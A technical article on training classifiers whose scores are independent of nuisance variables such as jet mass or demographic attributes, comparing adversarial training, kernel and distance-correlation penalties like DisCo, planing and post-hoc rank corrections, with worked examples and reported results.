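Another adversarial method, from *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), originally took three training steps per round and had a tunable number of inner updates. With a gradient reversal layer, it needed one step and no such setting, and it performed about as well at labelling the pixels of images. However, the adversary then gets no extra updates to catch up with the predictor.

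### What the proposition guarantees

Louppe and colleagues prove that their value function has the right optimum. Their Proposition 1 concerns the case λ = 1 and says that if a minimax solution exists with

E = H(Y | X) − H(Z),

then its classifier is both optimal and pivotal. "Optimal" here means as accurate as possible for someone who sees X but not Z.

The proof begins with the adversary. For a fixed predictor, L_r is smallest when r(z | s) equals the true conditional probability p(z | s), and its value is then the conditional entropy H(Z | f(X)). Substituting this into E, and using the fact that mutual information is H(Z) − H(Z | f(X)), gives

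E = L_f − H(Z | f(X)) = L_f + I(f(X); Z) − H(Z).

The predictor cannot change H(Z), the entropy of the nuisance variable, so against an optimal adversary it minimises its prediction loss plus the mutual information between its score and the nuisance variable. This is the penalised objective with mutual information as the measure of dependence.

Each of the two terms has its own minimum. The cross-entropy L_f is at least H(Y | X), with equality only if the score equals the true probability of the label given X. Mutual information is at least zero, with equality only if the score is independent of Z. Therefore

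E ≥ H(Y | X) − H(Z),

and only a classifier that is both optimal and pivotal reaches the bound. With a weight λ, the same steps give L_f + λI(f(X); Z) − λH(Z) and a bound of H(Y | X) − λH(Z).

The result assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity, that the adversary reaches its optimum for every predictor, and that a classifier with both properties exists. Often no such classifier exists, because the nuisance variable affects the boundary between the classes. The bound then can't be reached, and λ sets the compromise between the two properties. Louppe and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that the algorithm converges to the minimax solution when the adversary takes a finite number of steps per round, as it always does in practice.

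If the adversary receives examples of one class only, such as background, its best loss becomes H(Z | f(X), Y = 0). This cannot exceed H(Z | Y = 0), so the bound becomes H(Y | X) − H(Z | Y = 0). Reaching it requires the score to be independent of Z among background events, but the score can still depend on Z among signal events. To enforce independence within every class, one can give the adversary the label as an extra input. The penalty is then the conditional mutual information I(f(X); Z | Y), which is zero when the score only repeats the label, and H(Z | Y) replaces H(Z) in the bound.

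### A Gaussian example

The two-class example from the first section shows what a pivotal classifier gives up. The classes are equally common and normally distributed, with class 0 centred at (0, 0) and class 1 at (1, 1 + z). Each coordinate has variance 1 in both classes, and the covariance between the coordinates is −0.5 in class 0 and 0 in class 1.

Consider linear scores, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The difference between the score of a random class 1 point and that of a random class 0 point is normal, with mean w₁ + w₂(1 + z) and variance 2w₁² − w₁w₂ + 2w₂². The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

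AUC(z) = Φ( (w₁ + w₂(1 + z)) / √(2w₁² − w₁w₂ + 2w₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

When a classifier is trained on all values of z, the second coordinate of class 1 has variance 2, because the shift adds a variance of 1. The best linear score for that pooled data is 7x₁ + 5x₂, and its AUC at a given z is Φ((12 + 5z)/√113). The only linear pivot is x₁ alone, because the class 1 scores change with z if x₂ has any weight. Its AUC is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76, for every z. The table also gives the share of class 1 points that each score accepts when its threshold accepts 17 per cent of class 0.

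| z | AUC, 7x₁ + 5x₂ | AUC, x₁ alone | Class 1 accepted, 7x₁ + 5x₂ | Class 1 accepted, x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 55% | 52% |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 76% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 90% | 52% |

A conference reviewer of the paper by Louppe and colleagues objected that the adversary makes the classifier worse on easy cases to match its performance on hard ones, and saw no advantage in that. The table supports the first part of the objection. The pivot loses a great deal at z = 1, gains almost nothing at z = −1, and at this threshold accepts fewer class 1 points at all three values of z.

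Using x₁ alone helps when someone has to estimate a total from a count. Suppose that 757 class 1 points pass the threshold on 7x₁ + 5x₂. The total number of class 1 points would be 1,000 if z = 0, about 840 if z = 1 and about 1,390 if z = −1, so the count doesn't determine the total when z is unknown. A threshold on x₁ accepts 52 per cent of class 1 points whatever z is, so the count determines the total up to ordinary sampling error. Whether this is worth the lost accuracy depends on the use. In the same paper's experiment with pileup, a moderate λ improved a particle search, while a very large one harmed it.

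Louppe and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on this problem, along with an adversary of the same size. After adversarial training, the score distributions at z = −1, 0 and 1 were almost identical, and the contours of equal score were nearly vertical, so the score depended on x₁ and hardly at all on x₂. The network was close to the pivot in the table. The best probability based on x₁ alone is 1/(1 + e^(½ − x₁)), which runs from 0.18 to 0.82 as x₁ goes from −1 to 2. Over that range, the contour levels in the slides by Louppe and colleagues run from 0.12 to 0.84, compared with up to 1.0 before adversarial training.

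In the training curves, the predictor's loss rose at first as it gave up accuracy for independence, and the adversary's loss climbed towards 1.419, the value for an uninformative score. Later the predictor recovered some of its accuracy. The plot of the adversary's loss covers only 1.36 to 1.42, so the adversary extracted at most about 0.06 nats (natural-log units) of information from the scores. The total loss was near −70, which implies a λ of about 50. A dependence that visibly distorts the scores can amount to very little information, so the penalty needs a large weight to influence the predictor.

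The total never reached the bound, and Louppe and colleagues conclude that no classifier is both optimal and pivotal here. The same reviewer replied that the gap might reflect only the network's limited capacity. But this example's formulas imply that the optimal score depends on z, however large the network. When x₂ is large, class 1 is far more probable than class 0, so an optimal score is high there, and raising z moves class 1 points into that region.

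### A saddle point instead of a minimum

Ordinary training goes downhill on a fixed loss. Adversarial training looks for a saddle point, which is a minimum with respect to the predictor's weights and a maximum with respect to the adversary's. Yadav, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets with Prediction Methods*, explain why gradient steps can fail to settle there, using a function simple enough to solve by hand. Its one-dimensional version is

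L(u, v) = uv.

Let u stand for how strongly the score rises with Z, and v for how strongly the adversary relies on such a rise. The predictor changes u to lower L, and the adversary changes v to raise it. The saddle point is at (0, 0), where the score does not depend on Z. If u is positive, v grows. Once v is positive, u falls, and it becomes negative while v is still positive. Then v falls too, and (u, v) circles the saddle point.

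Whether the circling grows, stays about the same size or shrinks depends on how the two variables are updated. In an example with a step size of 0.1, training starts at a distance of 1 from the saddle point. If both variables update at once, as they do with gradient reversal, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01 per step and reaches 1.64 after 100 steps. If they update alternately, it stays close to 1. Yadav and colleagues propose a third scheme, which computes the adversary's step as if the predictor had already repeated its last one. The distance then falls to about 0.6 after 100 steps.

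They tested the scheme by training a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, after adding speckle noise to 70 per cent of the odd digits and 30 per cent of the even ones. After ordinary training, a new classifier could detect the noise from the network's inner layer with 100 per cent accuracy. When they trained against an adversary, the prediction step made no difference at a low learning rate. At a rate ten times higher, the default for the Adam optimiser, training collapsed without the step but stayed stable with it. The target for the adversary's accuracy was 70 per cent rather than 50, because a representation that keeps the label lets the adversary guess "noisy" for odd digits and "clean" for even ones, which is right 70 per cent of the time.

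Real networks aren't as simple as uv, and near a well-behaved equilibrium, small enough steps converge. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* says that stochastic gradient descent with the reversal layer converges to a saddle point. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, show that this guarantee can fail unless the learning rate stays below a bound. They treat the inner layers, the label predictor and the adversary as three players in a game, which is at equilibrium when none can lower its own loss by a small change in its own weights. Gradient descent uses only the direction at the start of each step, so it drifts outwards on a curved path. Runge–Kutta methods, standard tools for solving differential equations, also evaluate the gradient at intermediate points and so follow the curve more closely. In the 2022 paper's experiments, these methods improved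 results by up to 3.5 per cent with fewer than half the training iterations.

Instability makes the method laborious to tune. Besides λ, one has to choose the adversary's size, both learning rates, the number K and the starting point. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, varied several of these settings while training networks on tweets with an adversary for the author's race, gender or age. The best adversary had 8,000 hidden units for gender and 500 for age, and for race no larger adversary did better than the original 300 units. At λ = 5, sentiment classification fell to chance. Using several adversaries at once sometimes helped, but with five the main task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the network could not learn the main task at all.

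### The adversary's loss as a measure of dependence

The proof of Proposition 1 needs an optimal adversary. A real one falls short, and the error always goes the same way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, give the size of the gap. The information that an adversary detects is H(Z) − L_r, and

I(f(X); Z) − [H(Z) − L_r] = average of KL( p(z | s) ‖ r(z | s) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the adversary's estimate is a lower bound on the true dependence. In the earlier jet example, the score after ordinary training carries 0.28 bits about the mass. An adversary stuck at a probability of 0.5 for every jet has a loss of exactly 1 bit, and the penalty then registers no dependence at all.

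Training a predictor to minimise a lower bound on the dependence between its score and Z can reduce the true dependence or widen the gap between it and the bound, and the training curves look the same in both cases. A high adversary loss may therefore mean that the score is independent of Z, or that it still depends on Z in a way this particular adversary does not detect.

To check whether a predictor still carries information about Z, one can freeze it and train a new classifier, called a probe, from scratch to predict Z from its scores or representations. If the probe is more accurate than guessing on held-out examples, information about Z remains. Since the predictor no longer changes, the probe can train to convergence on a fixed target, which the adversary never had. If Z is associated with the label, the probe should train and test on data in which the two are balanced, or it may succeed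 only because the representation predicts the label. The result is a lower bound on the remaining information because another kind of probe might find more, so it is worth trying several.

### Evidence from fresh probes

Elazar and Goldberg made this check well known. Their networks predicted either a tweet's sentiment, labelled from its emojis, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The data were balanced, so guessing the hidden attribute would be right 50 per cent of the time. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in every case, but a new probe with the same architecture, trained on the same data, was more accurate.

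| Main task | Hidden attribute | Probe accuracy without an adversary | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed over half of the accuracy above chance in the sentiment task but little of it for gender and age, although the adversary appeared to fail equally in all four cases. These accuracies can correspond to very little information. For a balanced binary attribute, an accuracy of 56.0 per cent can reflect as little as about 0.01 bits, and 63.1 per cent as little as about 0.05. With so little information present, an adversary that missed it would have only a slightly higher loss than one that found it.

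Elazar and Goldberg found that the network had not fully hidden the attribute even in its own training examples, so overfitting does not seem to explain the probes' success. Probes trained and tested on separate parts of the training data reached accuracies between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent. Rare words, which get few updates during training, are a better-supported explanation. Tweets whose authors' race the probes consistently identified contained less frequent words than tweets on which the probes did no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg advised against trusting the adversary's score and recommended verifying the result with a separate classifier, preferably on unseen data.

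Later work has found the same gap with other data and newer methods. Chen and colleagues tested six adversarial methods on motion-sensor recordings. The methods alter the data to hide a person's gender and identity while preserving information about the activity. Leakage was measured by normalised accuracy gain, which rises with a classifier's accuracy. For gender, the methods' own adversaries scored between 0 and 18 per cent during training, while fresh classifiers scored between 56 and 66 per cent. The four methods whose own adversaries scored lowest, at 1.3 per cent or less, all leaked more than the two whose adversaries scored 14 and 18 per cent, though results for those two varied widely between runs. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their attack was a plain supervised classifier that others could train.

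*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compares ways of removing race or gender from a language model's representations. The researchers ran several nonlinear probes on each result and reported the most accurate. On versions of BERT fine-tuned for the main task, the best of the existing methods, one of which was adversarial, left the probe 12 to 14 points above chance on three datasets. Their own method, which penalises a kernel measure of dependence instead of training an adversary, brought the probes close to chance.

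A weak probe can be enough to find information that an adversary failed to remove. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, with an adversary for attributes such as tissue and the source dataset. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off as intended, but logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, still recovered a considerable part of the attributes from the inner layer. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversary's weight grew, but not steadily. Paul and colleagues attribute the leak to the adversary's limited capacity and to attributes that are associated with age, so that removing them fully would remove part of the signal.

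Reports of adversarial training still sometimes rely on the adversary's own performance. *A Multimodal Domain-Adversarial Network for Fragmentation Background Suppression* (2026) describes a classifier for atomic nuclei in a particle detector, trained to represent real and simulated events similarly. The domain classifier scored 0.515 on the events used for adversarial training, close to the 0.5 of guessing, and the paper properly labels this a training-sample diagnostic. But Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries were also near chance when fresh probes could still recover the information. Training also used spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the domain classifier's output can change with its input. This steadies training but may make the domain classifier less sensitive to small differences, which is another reason to use a separate probe without that limit.

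Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, conclude that adversarial training alone does not guarantee removal of an unwanted attribute. They instead train one network to compress a representation and another to rebuild it from the compressed version plus the attribute, with a penalty on dependence between the compressed version and the attribute. They prove that perfect rebuilding and exact independence together remove the attribute and nothing else, provided that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. They caution that training on a finite sample may not meet those conditions, so they too test the result with nonlinear probes.

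Nearly all of this leakage was in representations or altered data with many dimensions, which can carry information in many ways that an adversary may miss. Louppe and colleagues' adversary receives a single number, the score, and when Z takes only a few values, one can plot the score's distribution for each and compare them directly. The probes therefore cast the most doubt on claims about representations. For a score, the remaining difficulties are unstable training and tuning.

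## Penalties computed directly from samples

Adversarial training is hard to stabilise because the adversary must keep learning while the predictor changes. Some measures of dependence involve no learning, because a fixed formula computes them from any minibatch. These formulas all compare pairs of examples, and their gradients show how to move each score to reduce the measure.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

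If Z takes only two values, the score is independent of Z when its distribution P at Z = 0 matches its distribution Q at Z = 1. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the gap between P and Q with a kernel, a function k(s, t) whose value is the similarity of two scores. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)² / 2h²),

which equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how fast it falls. The squared MMD is

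MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)],

where s and s′ are independent draws from P, and t and t′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarities within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between groups. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

A minibatch estimate of the MMD replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of examples. Leaving out the pairs that match an example with itself makes the estimate unbiased. For example, let h = 0.2 and let a minibatch have scores of 0.2 and 0.4 at Z = 0, and 0.6 and 0.8 at Z = 1. The similarity within each group is 0.607 and the average similarity between groups is 0.222, so the estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77. If the scores were 0.2 and 0.8 in one group and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, the estimate would be −0.12. An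 unbiased estimate can be negative even though the true MMD cannot.

*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2012) gives a second definition of MMD as the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, over all functions in a family determined by the kernel. Training an adversary also searches for a function that tells the groups apart, but MMD needs no training because its best function has a formula.

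### Why the kernel matters

With a poorly chosen kernel, MMD can be zero even when the two distributions differ. For the kernel k(s, t) = st, the squared MMD is the squared difference between the two group means. Suppose every score is 0.5 at Z = 0, while at Z = 1 half the scores are 0.1 and half are 0.9. The means are equal, so this MMD is zero even though the score depends on Z.

Kernels for which the MMD is zero only when P = Q are called characteristic. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) names the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels as examples. This property guarantees only that the MMD is nonzero when P and Q differ, so a badly chosen bandwidth can still make it tiny for very different distributions. In the same example, a Gaussian kernel with h = 0.4 gives a squared MMD of 0.35, while one with h = 10 gives about 0.000002. A very narrow kernel instead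 gives almost every pair of distinct scores a similarity near zero, so a small change in a score barely affects the penalty, and training gets almost no gradient.

The usual rule sets the kernel bandwidth h to the median distance between all pairs of examples. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) points out that this rule fails when P and Q differ at a scale other than that of their overall spread. If scores range from 0 to 1 but the two groups differ only in ripples 0.05 wide, a kernel with a bandwidth of 0.3 averages out the ripples.

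The right bandwidth also grows with the number of dimensions. According to *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014), MMD has poor power to detect a difference in means when the bandwidth grows more slowly than the square root of the dimension. For a layer of 200 independent units with unit variance, the median rule gives a bandwidth of about 20. A bandwidth of 1 is sensible for a single score but would be far too narrow for this layer.

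An MMD penalty on a representation also has a trivial solution, in which every example maps to the same point. The prediction loss counteracts this collapse, but less effectively as λ grows. In *Learning Invariant Representations using Inverse Contrastive Loss* (2021), Akash, Lokhande and colleagues therefore use a loss that pulls together examples with different values of Z and pushes apart examples with the same value. For a balanced binary Z, they prove that this loss is an MMD plus a term that discourages collapse. It also works for a continuous Z if any two values within a chosen distance count as the same.

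### Continuous nuisance variables

Jet mass doesn't divide jets into two groups, so another comparison is needed. The score S and the nuisance variable Z are independent when their joint distribution equals the product of their separate distributions. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the squared MMD between those two. It uses one kernel k for scores and another, l, for nuisance values:

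HSIC(S, Z) = E[k(s, s′) l(z, z′)] + E[k(s, s′)] E[l(z, z′)] − 2E[k(s, s′) l(z, z″)],

where (s, z), (s′, z′) and (s″, z″) are three independent examples. HSIC is large when pairs with unusually similar scores also tend to have unusually similar nuisance values.

Distance covariance has the same form, with distances in place of similarities:

dCov²(S, Z) = E[|s − s′| |z − z′|] + E[|s − s′|] E[|z − z′|] − 2E[|s − s′| |z − z″|].

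Squared distance correlation divides this by the corresponding quantities for each variable with itself:

dCor²(S, Z) = dCov²(S, Z) / (dCov(S, S) dCov(Z, Z)).

It lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only under independence. Without the division, a network could cut the penalty tenfold during training by squeezing all its scores into a tenth of their range, which would leave their order and their dependence on Z unchanged.

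Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that distance covariance is a special case of HSIC. If both kernels have the form

k(z, z′) = ½(|z| + |z′| − |z − z′|),

then dCov² = 4 HSIC. The terms |z| and |z′| each involve only one example, so they cancel out of the formula, and what remains of each kernel is minus half a distance. Two kernels contribute two halves, hence the factor of four. By the same argument, a distance-based measure of the gap between two distributions, the energy distance, is twice the squared MMD.

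Distance correlation is therefore itself a choice of kernel, one with no bandwidth, which is convenient but not always the most sensitive option. Raising the distances to a power between 0 and 2 gives a family of such measures. Leyder, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024) note in *Is Distance Correlation Robust?* that as the power approaches 2, distance covariance (after the matching root) becomes proportional to the size of the ordinary covariance, which detects only linear dependence.

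### Distance correlation on three points

In the earlier example of three equally likely points, x = −1, 0 and 1, with y = x², the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is zero. Distance covariance starts from the distances between points.

| Pair of points | Distance in x | Distance in y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 and x = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0 and x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = −1 and x = 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

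The averages include all nine ordered pairs, so each row counts twice, and the three pairs of a point with itself contribute zeros. The average distance is 8/9 in x and 4/9 in y, and the average product is 4/9.

For the last term, we need the average distance from each point to all three points. In x these averages are 1, 2/3 and 1, and in y they are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying them point by point gives 1/3, 4/9 and 1/3, whose average is 10/27. Therefore

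dCov²(x, y) = 4/9 + (8/9)(4/9) − 2(10/27) = 8/81.

The same steps give 40/81 for x with itself and 16/81 for y with itself, so

dCor²(x, y) = (8/81) / √(40/81 × 16/81) ≈ 0.32.

The result comes from the middle point, which is closer than average to the other points in x but farther than average from them in y. Distance covariance detects any such pattern, linear or not.

### The DisCo loss

Kasieczka and Shih turned distance correlation into a training penalty for jet classifiers and called the method DisCo. Their loss is

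L = L_class + λ dCor²(m, f), computed on background jets only,

where L_class is the usual classification loss, m is the jet mass and f is the classifier's score. For each minibatch, the algorithm picks out the background jets, computes the distances between their masses and between their scores, and adds the resulting squared distance correlation to the loss. The only new setting is λ.

Kasieczka and Shih used minibatches of 2,048 jets because large ones made the penalty numerically more stable. Their training set had 250,000 signal and 110,000 background jets, so a minibatch drawn in those proportions contains about 630 background jets.

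The plain sample estimate is biased upwards. It pairs each example with itself, which gives a distance of zero in both variables, so the estimate is positive even when the variables are independent. The bias shrinks as 1/n with sample size n. For two independent normal variables, the formulas above imply a squared distance correlation of roughly 3.2/n, which is 0.1 for 32 examples and 0.005 for 630. An unbiased estimator exists, but Kasieczka and Shih found no practical benefit from it at their batch size.

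With the DisCo penalty, every update is meant to lower the same function, so training doesn't have to find a saddle point. The penalty also can't fall below zero, whereas an adversarial loss has no lower limit because the predictor can always gain by making the adversary's loss larger. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights even without the penalty, so Kasieczka and Shih's claim that the penalty keeps the loss convex is too strong.

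### The W-tagging comparison

Kasieczka and Shih tested DisCo by reproducing a 2018 study in which the ATLAS collaboration compared ways of making W-jet classifiers independent of mass. They simulated W jets and ordinary jets with masses from 50 to 300 GeV and transverse momenta from 300 to 400 GeV, and gave the classifiers the same structure variables that ATLAS used. The comparison covered six methods.

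| Method | How it reduces dependence on mass |
|---|---|
| Adversary | A second network predicts the mass distribution from the score |
| DisCo | The loss includes the squared distance correlation between mass and score |
| uBoost | Boosted decision trees give more weight to jets at masses where too few pass the cut |
| Linear correction | One structure variable has its linear trend with mass subtracted |
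| Nearest-neighbour correction | One structure variable has a mass-dependent threshold subtracted, estimated from similar background jets |
| Planing | Training weights make the mass histograms of signal and background identical |

The comparison used one number for accuracy and another for independence. The accuracy measure was R50, the background rejection at a signal efficiency of 50 per cent. It is the reciprocal of the fraction of background jets that pass when the cut is set so that half the W jets pass. If 2 per cent of the background passes, R50 is 50.

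Independence was 1/JSD50. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two histograms P and Q is

JSD(P, Q) = H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where H is the entropy in bits. It runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms that don't overlap. JSD50 compares the masses of all background jets with the masses of those that pass the cut at 50 per cent signal efficiency. In the earlier example of 100 background jets, half were near the W mass, but after ordinary training four-fifths of the high-scoring ones were. The JSD between these two mixes is 0.073, so 1/JSD is about 14. Higher values mean less sculpting.

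Finite sample size limits how high 1/JSD can go. Kasieczka and Shih used 50 mass bins and 770,000 background jets for testing. If 77,000 of these passed the cut, random fluctuations would produce a JSD of about 0.0001 even for a perfectly independent score, so values of 1/JSD near 10,000 couldn't be distinguished from perfect independence.

In the ATLAS study, the adversary had given the highest rejection for a given level of independence. DisCo performed about as well, including when the classifier was a convolutional network trained on jet images, a more powerful model that might have been harder for the penalty to constrain, and when the task was to find jets from top quarks. Kasieczka and Shih trained six networks for each value of λ and found that results varied by a similar amount for the two methods. Their versions of the older methods also closely matched ATLAS's results, so poor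 tuning of the adversary is unlikely to explain why DisCo did as well.

The main difference was that the adversary took more work to train. It modeled the mass distribution with 20 Gaussians, and its training had three phases: 200 passes through the data for the classifier alone, 20 for the adversary alone and 200 for both together. Each phase had its own learning rates and decay rates, all tuned by hand. DisCo needed only a scan over λ, from 0 to 600.

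Planing did surprisingly well. It produces one classifier instead of a range of trade-offs, and this classifier lay on DisCo's curve, although DisCo could reach greater independence. As Bradshaw and colleagues describe it, each training jet gets a weight inversely proportional to the number of jets of its class with a similar mass. This flattens the mass histogram for both signal and background, so mass alone carries no information about the label. In their own test, planing reduced the neural network's area under the curve from 0.872 to 0.778 but greatly reduced sculpting. It also needed very little computation, while the adversary and uBoost took 10 to 100 times longer to train than their ordinary counterparts.

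Planing doesn't guarantee independence, because other variables can still change with mass. Suppose a structure variable equals the mass plus random noise for background jets, and is one unit higher for signal jets. Even with flat mass histograms, a classifier trained only on this variable will score higher values higher, and so will select more heavy background jets than light ones.

Physicists still use the JSD to compare taggers. *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (2026) reports consistently lower JSD values for a transformer trained on signals of many masses than for an older tagger trained with an adversary, though the two also differ in architecture.

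### Comparisons on images and text

*DISCO*, a different method from the physicists' DisCo, measures distance correlation among examples with similar labels. It therefore penalises dependence conditional on the label, whereas DisCo penalises dependence only among background events. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on data in which the label was associated with a nuisance variable. For the images, they chose settings on unbiased validation data and tested on data without the association. The FairFace task was to predict the sex recorded for a face, with skin tone as the nuisance. The Waterbirds task was to tell water birds from land birds, with the background scenery as the nuisance. For the sentence pairs of MNLI, the nuisance was again the presence of a negation word. The table gives balanced accuracy for the images and worst-group accuracy for MNLI.

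| Penalty | FairFace | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 73.0% | 61.6% |
| Adversary | 84.6% | 84.5% | 35.6% |
| MMD within each label | 82.4% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| Conditional distance correlation | 85.0% | 87.4% | 76.0% |

The same image network trained on data without the association reached 90.4 per cent on FairFace and 90.8 per cent on Waterbirds. The penalties recovered between half and about four-fifths of the lost accuracy, and on each image task they were within three percentage points of one another. On FairFace, the gap between the adversary and distance correlation was smaller than the variation between runs. On MNLI, the adversary did much worse than no penalty, and MMD barely helped. Yet Veitch and colleagues found that the same kind of MMD penalty greatly raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI. They used a larger language model, and the kernel and tuning may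 have differed too, so the weak MMD result is probably due to the set-up as much as the method. The proponents of a new method ran this comparison, but they report searching a wider range of settings for most of the rival methods than for their own.

### What the penalties miss

A small minibatch gives a noisy estimate of the penalty, especially when some values of Z are rare. If one hospital supplies 1 per cent of the patients, only about one in seven minibatches of 64 contains at least two patients from that hospital, the minimum required for an unbiased MMD estimate to include the similarity within that group. Requiring independence within each label leaves even fewer examples in each group.

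A single outlier can also dominate a small minibatch. Leyder and colleagues proved that replacing one data point can push distance correlation arbitrarily close to 1, even when the variables are otherwise independent. By their approximation, an outlier at distance s adds about 4s²/n² to the distance variance. A standard normal variable has a distance variance of 0.40, so the outlier contributes as much as all the other data when s is about a third of n. That is 10 standard deviations for a minibatch of 32, but over 600 for one of 2,000. Jet masses between 50 and 300 GeV can't be that extreme, but unbounded quantities such as energies might be. Replacing each value by its rank removes the problem and preserves independence.

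Large minibatches don't ensure stable training either. Vavřička, Sýkora and Schott (2025), in *A Numerical Rosenblatt Method for Forced Variable Independence*, trained convolutional networks to find a heavy particle called a W′ boson in simulated events, with the mass of a pair of jets as Z. They used minibatches of 10,000, the largest they could manage, so that the DisCo penalty would affect training. They tried 21 penalty weights from 0 to 10, with ten runs at each, and many networks collapsed to an area under the curve of 0.5, no better than guessing. Only one run reached the independence they wanted without collapsing, so a method with a single hyperparameter can still need tuning. Kasieczka and Shih had trained with weights up to 600 and reported no such failures, so the instability probably depends on the network, the data and the training schedule.

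Dependence in a rare region is the hardest to detect. Suppose P and Q are identical except in a fraction ε of examples, where their distributions are P₁ and Q₁. The identical parts cancel, and

MMD²(P, Q) = ε² MMD²(P₁, Q₁).

If the difference affects 1 per cent of examples, the penalty is 10,000 times smaller than if it affected them all.

Distance correlation is also insensitive to dependence confined to the highest scores, which matters for searches with tight cuts. Suppose half the background jets are near the W mass, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every jet with a score above 0.99 is near the W mass. Below 0.99, mass and score are independent. The squared distance correlation between the score and being near the W mass is then about 0.0003. In a minibatch with 630 background jets, the estimate has a bias of about 0.0025, and its random variation between minibatches is about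 as large. Only a penalty weight in the hundreds would make this dependence contribute much to the loss.

A cut that keeps the top 10 per cent of this background would look almost independent of mass, with 55 per cent of the surviving jets near the W mass and a 1/JSD of about 670. A cut that keeps the top 1 per cent would leave only jets near the W mass, with a 1/JSD of 3. A good 1/JSD50 is therefore weak evidence of independence at tighter cuts, and one has to check independence at the cut the analysis will use.

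### Correcting the score after training

One alternative is to leave training unchanged and correct the score afterwards. Vavřička and colleagues replace each jet's score with its rank among background jets of the same mass. If a jet scores higher than 90 per cent of background jets with its mass, its new score is 0.9. A cut at 0.9 then keeps 10 per cent of the background at every mass, and any other cut also keeps the same fraction at every mass. They prove that the new score is exactly independent of mass for continuous distributions. With a finite sample, they have to estimate the ranks, either on a grid with smaller cells where the data are dense or by smoothing over jets of similar mass.

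On the W′ task, both versions were at least as independent of mass as DisCo and kept nearly all of the original classifier's area under the curve. The correction preserves the ranking of jets with the same mass, so it loses no accuracy among them. An ideal classifier that takes mass as an input already ranks those jets in the best possible order, so a penalty during training could not improve that ranking.

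*Robust semi-parametric signal detection in particle physics* (Chakravarti, Kania and colleagues, 2024) corrects the score with optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement. The correction can also be partial, which leaves some dependence but preserves more accuracy. The paper compares this approach with DisCo, an adversary, planing and moment decomposition (a penalty that enforces a weaker condition than independence), and finds that it performs better at high levels of independence.

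These corrections need the value of Z for every new example, so they work for jet mass, which the detector measures, but not for an unknown parameter such as an energy scale. They also don't suit an inner layer with hundreds of units, because a rank requires a single number. Rare regions remain difficult. Vavřička and colleagues estimated their ranks from 25,000 background jets, and the grid that worked best had 65 mass bins. Each bin therefore held roughly 390 jets, and only about four of them determine where the top 1 per cent begins.

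## Conditioning on a continuous label

The penalties that enforce conditional independence split each minibatch by label. With two balanced classes, a minibatch of 256 holds about 128 examples of each, enough to estimate an MMD within each class. But many labels are continuous, such as a patient's age, a particle's energy or a camera's angle. Few examples in a minibatch then share a label, so the penalty can't be estimated this way.

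Sorting the labels into bins is only a partial solution. Suppose labels are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and Z equals Y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A perfect predictor, f(X) = Y, satisfies f(X) ⟂ Z | Y because its score is constant at each value of Y. Within a bin, however, Y still varies and Z varies with it, so the score and Z are correlated.

| Number of bins | Examples per bin in a minibatch of 256 | Correlation between the perfect score and Z inside a bin |
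|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 26 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.03 |

Wide bins penalise a predictor that has done nothing wrong, and narrow ones leave too few examples to measure anything.

### Removing the label's influence before training

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid the split with a penalty named CIRCE, for conditional independence regression covariance. It relies on a result that J. J. Daudin published in 1980. A score f(X) is independent of Z given Y if and only if

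E[ g(f(X)) · ( h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y] ) ] = 0

for all functions g and h with a finite mean square. The bracket is a residual, the part of h(Z, Y) that the label does not predict.

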